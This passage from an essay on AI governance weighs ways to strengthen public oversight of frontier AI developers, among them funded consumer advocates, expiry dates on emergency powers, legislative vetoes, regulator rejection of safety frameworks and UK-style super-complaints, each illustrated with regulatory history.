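Public comment helps most when someone speaks for ordinary people. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, studied 40 rules from four US agencies. Businesses sent more than half the comments, and the agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted. Getting more comments does not solve the problem. When the Federal Communications Commission asked about internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made fake comments easier to write and harder to spot.

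**Funded seats** address this imbalance more directly. California's utilities regulator repays the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014) that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with an official consumer advocate. A levy on frontier developers could fund a similar advocate at little cost to them. Choosing who speaks for the public would be harder, since a union, a civil-rights group and an organisation worried about human extinction would ask for very different things.

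**Free access** to standards may cost standards bodies less than they fear. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards that the government had made part of the law. The standards bodies could not show that years of free posting had hurt them, and one had increased its sales. But free access does not let readers change a standard, so it mostly helps the other remedies work better.

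Expiry dates suit emergency powers best. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days of issuing either. These limits seem about right for a power that could stop a company's main business.

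Expiry dates are riskier for protections that are meant to be permanent. In July 2023 Congress did not renew a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks, and inspectors lost the power to enforce it. If an AI safety rule had an expiry date, a developer that disliked it would only need to delay its renewal. Compulsory reviews, like the yearly recommendations that California's legislature receives, make politicians look at a rule without the risk that it will lapse.

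A **legislative veto** lets elected representatives cancel a rule. The US Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot do this by a vote of one chamber, so it needs both chambers and usually the president's signature. In this procedure's first twenty years, Congress used it once, against a rule on workplace injuries that had taken about a decade to write. It then used it 16 times in 2017 and 2018. A veto can only cancel a rule, so it cannot strengthen one that is too weak. The EU's version is somewhat easier to use, because the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change to the AI Act's computing threshold by objecting within three months.

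Giving a regulator the power to reject frameworks would do the most to address weak thresholds. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to have a detailed safety case accepted by a regulator. Serious oil and gas leaks fell over the following years, though other reforms may have helped. Review worked less well in the United States. In 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, regulators approved a BP plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died four years earlier. An office with three overworked reviewers could easily approve a flawed frontier framework in the same way, so legislators who create this power should also fund enough staff to use it.

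Rights for outsiders help when the regulator does nothing. Cohen and Suzor argue that people can contest decisions about AI only if they can organise, no single body holds all the power, and they have independent sources of information. California does badly on the last two conditions, because developers are the first to judge their own rules and the state keeps their summaries of internal risks confidential.

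On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Cases like this are difficult because American courts usually require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, which someone who fears a catastrophe in five years will struggle to show.

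Legislators could let people sue without an injury, but rivals and campaigners would probably file many weak cases, and federal courts might still turn them away. Britain has a cheaper alternative. Certain consumer organisations can make a *super-complaint* to a regulator, which must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made one about insurance that banks were selling alongside loans. It helped start a series of inquiries, and banks eventually repaid customers about £38 billion. If watchdog groups had the same right in California, the Midas Project could have made the attorney general's office explain whether it thought OpenAI had broken its framework.
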